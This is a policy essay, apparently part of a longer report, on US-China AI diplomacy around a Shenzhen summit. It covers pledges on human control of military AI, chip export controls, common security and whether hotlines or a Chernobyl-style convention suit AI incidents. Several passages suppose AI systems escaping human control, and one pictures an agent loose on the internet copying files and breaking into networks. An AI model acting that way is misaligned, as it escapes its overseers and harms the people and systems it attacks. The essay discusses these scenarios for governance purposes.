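In November, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theoretical journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). The essay warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

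The race models left open how likely Chinese leaders think a catastrophe is. Daniel Kokotajlo had guessed that they gave little weight to loss of control. The *Qiushi* essay is evidence that the party accepts the danger as a legitimate topic of discussion, but not that Xi would give up anything to reduce it.

Bessent set out American hopes for the Shenzhen summit in a speech in New York on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he wanted the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to have a direct channel for serious incidents. He also said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", quoted in ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

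Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November and also had to cover trade, Iran and Taiwan. Trump then told NBC that they both favoured at least "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what the minimum was, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). He told Fox News that both supported safety regulations and would work on reasonable ones, according to News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026), which cites Reuters. Two months earlier, he had wanted to leave things as they were.

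The Chinese account was different. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi asks for more coordination against AI's safety risks and wants AI to remain under human control. The article mentions neither guardrails nor military AI.

The account of the military pledge comes from Bessent, who spoke on CNBC the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports two versions from him: that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The first would cover a drone that picks its own target, but the second might not. Either would go further than Xi and Joe Biden's 2024 statement, which concerned only nuclear weapons.

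Xi may have agreed to the pledge even though Xinhua did not mention it. The Chinese account of the 2024 meeting in Lima also left out military AI. But when only one side has described a pledge, that side has weak grounds for complaint if the other breaks it.

Little has followed. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither government had explained by 28 November how the military pledge would work. Xinhua did not say whether the conversation in Shenzhen counted as the promised November round of the dialogue, and no separate round was publicly known by early December. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where tariff cuts and the expiring trade truce will also take up their time.

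### Chips, exports and the wish to lead

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new measures also covered data centres in other countries where Chinese companies rent computing power. The most advanced chip that China could still buy under licence was Nvidia's H200. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said few Chinese orders were coming in because China was trying to build its own supply.

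China had proposed controls of its own on 16 October. The draft covers 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would regulate the deployment of restricted models abroad, but not foreigners' use of them through websites or apps. It would also exempt technology that developers have already made public. Until a final list takes effect, exporters must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

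Each government can describe its controls as protection. Washington does not want American chips to strengthen the Chinese armed forces, and Beijing gives preventing misuse as one of its aims. Each can also see the other's controls as an attempt to hold it back, which is how a security dilemma works. The same controls could help the two governments carry out an agreement to keep dangerous AI from terrorists, or to count the chips available for training, because either would require knowing who was buying and renting chips. The two governments now use these controls against each other, and nothing in the summit accounts suggests that they have discussed using them together.

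American officials also reject any larger system of rules. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". According to Stan, the United States had asked the G20 not to govern AI. In Shenzhen, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that he opposed "globalist regulation", but said that AI's harmful aspects needed careful management.

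This position is less of an obstacle to common security than it seems, because Trump could reject global rules and still accept limits that bound only the United States and China. The ABM and INF treaties were also bargains between two governments, with no world authority above them. Trump's wish to stay ahead is a more serious obstacle, because it conflicts with the Palme Commission's fourth principle, that superiority cannot bring security. On CNBC, Bessent called the technological lead of American laboratories the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using in cyberattacks.

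Each government has reason to doubt the other's sincerity. Chinese officials heard an American offer of cooperation and saw new chip restrictions in the same fortnight. Bessent said the two countries should have no illusions about their differences, and that he took a "very realistic" view of the relationship. To an American sceptic, Xi's call for human control commits China to nothing until he says what China would stop doing.

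### The results by Palme's standard

Xi has promoted "common security" since 2014, but the phrase does not appear in Xinhua's report from Shenzhen, and Bessent did not use it on CNBC. The comparison with Palme's programme therefore comes from outside observers. It depends on whether the two sides have accepted limits, whether each can verify the other's compliance, and whether either treats its rival's security as being in its own interest.

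The United States and China have accepted no limit on training, computing power or the release of models. The pledge on military decisions comes closest to a limit, because it would rule out something that each side might want to do. But the two sides have not agreed on a definition of human involvement, so the pledge might allow an officer to approve a hundred targets a minute on a computer's advice.

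The United States and China have not agreed on any verification either. An exchange of testing methods is useful, since inspectors would one day need a common way to measure what a model can do. The old Vienna talks stalled for years without an agreed count of troops. But exchanging methods does not show either country the results of the other's tests.

The evidence on the third test is mixed. Bessent spoke of shared risks and misunderstandings, which implies that an error by frightened Chinese officials could harm Americans. He also said in New York that the two countries' common aims should come before their competing interests, according to 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), which is close to the commission's language. But he was speaking of the relationship as a whole, and on AI he sought safety in an American lead. In its statements, China called for mutual respect and human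 control but did not concede that American fears of Chinese AI might be reasonable.

The remaining measures are confidence-building ones. Most are still promises, and they are limited even for measures of this kind. The table compares the AI channel with two earlier agreements, the US-Soviet agreement of 1971 on accidents with nuclear weapons and the Stockholm document on military exercises. The entries for AI draw on EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

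| | Nuclear accidents, 1971 | Stockholm, 1986 | AI incidents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What requires a message | An accidental or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and risk war | An exercise with 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | A "serious" incident, not yet defined |
| When | Immediately | 42 days ahead | Promptly, with no set time |
| Further duty | To make the weapon harmless | To admit inspectors on demand | None announced |
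| Who handles it | Leaders, by hotline if urgent | Foreign ministries | Not announced |

The commission opposed linkage, and in this respect the summits did meet its standard. Trade disputes have not halted the AI dialogue so far, although putting it inside the trade talks seemed to risk letting a quarrel over tariffs do so. The United States tightened its chip restrictions on 16 November, and Xi still discussed AI with Trump three days later.

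But the relationship depends heavily on Trump and Xi themselves. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Trump told Xi the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Common security, by contrast, is supposed to work between governments that do not like each other. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a research institute in Beijing, was more hopeful after the Washington summit. He told the Associated Press that working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms suggested an effort to make stability more durable than personal diplomacy could.

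### Are hotlines the wrong model?

News reports compared the AI channel to the nuclear hotline. Washington and Moscow set up the hotline in 1963, after messages during the Cuban missile crisis had taken hours to arrive. It suited the problem because the leaders it connected commanded the weapons. If one learned of an accidental launch, he could warn the other and order his forces to stand down.

An AI accident could differ in each of these respects. The company that built the system would probably learn of the accident before its government did, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026, and might be slow to report it. If the system had escaped control, the president could not order it to stop. An agent can copy files or break into a network in minutes, while officials are still deciding whom to call. Above all, a hotline helps only after something has gone wrong, and does not reduce the competition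 that leads developers to take risks.

China's record also raises a practical doubt about a crisis line, which is of little use if one side answers only when relations are good. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. His ministry said the United States had not created the right atmosphere. Six months earlier, China had cancelled several kinds of military talks over a visit to Taiwan by the speaker of the House of Representatives.

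A warning also has to be believable. Suppose an AI system run by a Chinese company attacks an American bank, and American officials think there is a 50 per cent chance that Beijing ordered it. Suppose also that the Chinese government would report 80 per cent of real accidents, but would claim an accident after 30 per cent of deliberate attacks. If a warning arrives, the chance that the attack was deliberate falls to about 27 per cent (0.15 ÷ 0.55). If none arrives, it rises to about 78 per cent (0.35 ÷ 0.45). The figures are invented, but the calculation shows that a channel can raise suspicion as well as reduce it, because silence becomes evidence of a deliberate attack. If the Chinese government were as likely to claim an accident after a deliberate attack as after a real accident, the Americans would learn nothing from the warning.

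The convention that followed the Chernobyl reactor accident may be a better model. The Soviet government announced the April 1986 accident two days after it happened, and only after a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Within five months, governments agreed on a convention that requires a country to notify others of a nuclear accident that might affect them, and to give its time, place and nature. A similar rule for AI would define which events count, require companies to report them to their own governments, and set a deadline for telling the other side. The Global Compact's 72-hour deadline could be too long for an agent loose on the internet.

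The argument for starting with small steps is that nothing better is available. The United States and China cannot agree on what to call the technology, and they are unlikely to let inspectors into each other's data centres soon. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy in Washington, told Ng that both sides might want to begin with something relatively easy to build trust. He was thinking of farm trade and considered AI much harder, but the reasoning also applies within AI, where a warning about an accident requires a smaller concession than a limit on training. Even Scher and colleagues' plan for a ban on superintelligence starts with small steps of this kind.

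Cold War history gives some support to this view, since the voluntary notices agreed at Helsinki led to the compulsory inspections agreed at Stockholm. But that took eleven years and depended on a Soviet leader who wanted an agreement, and there may be less time to make similar progress on AI.

The two views conflict less than they seem to, since critics of hotlines object mainly to agreeing on nothing more. A small step is worth more if it prepares for a larger one, as a shared definition of an incident would. To write the definition, both governments would have to say which AI behaviour they consider dangerous, and they would need the same list to agree on any later limit. The Miami meeting could realistically produce a definition, because agreeing on one would not require either side to slow its AI development or reveal a trade secret.
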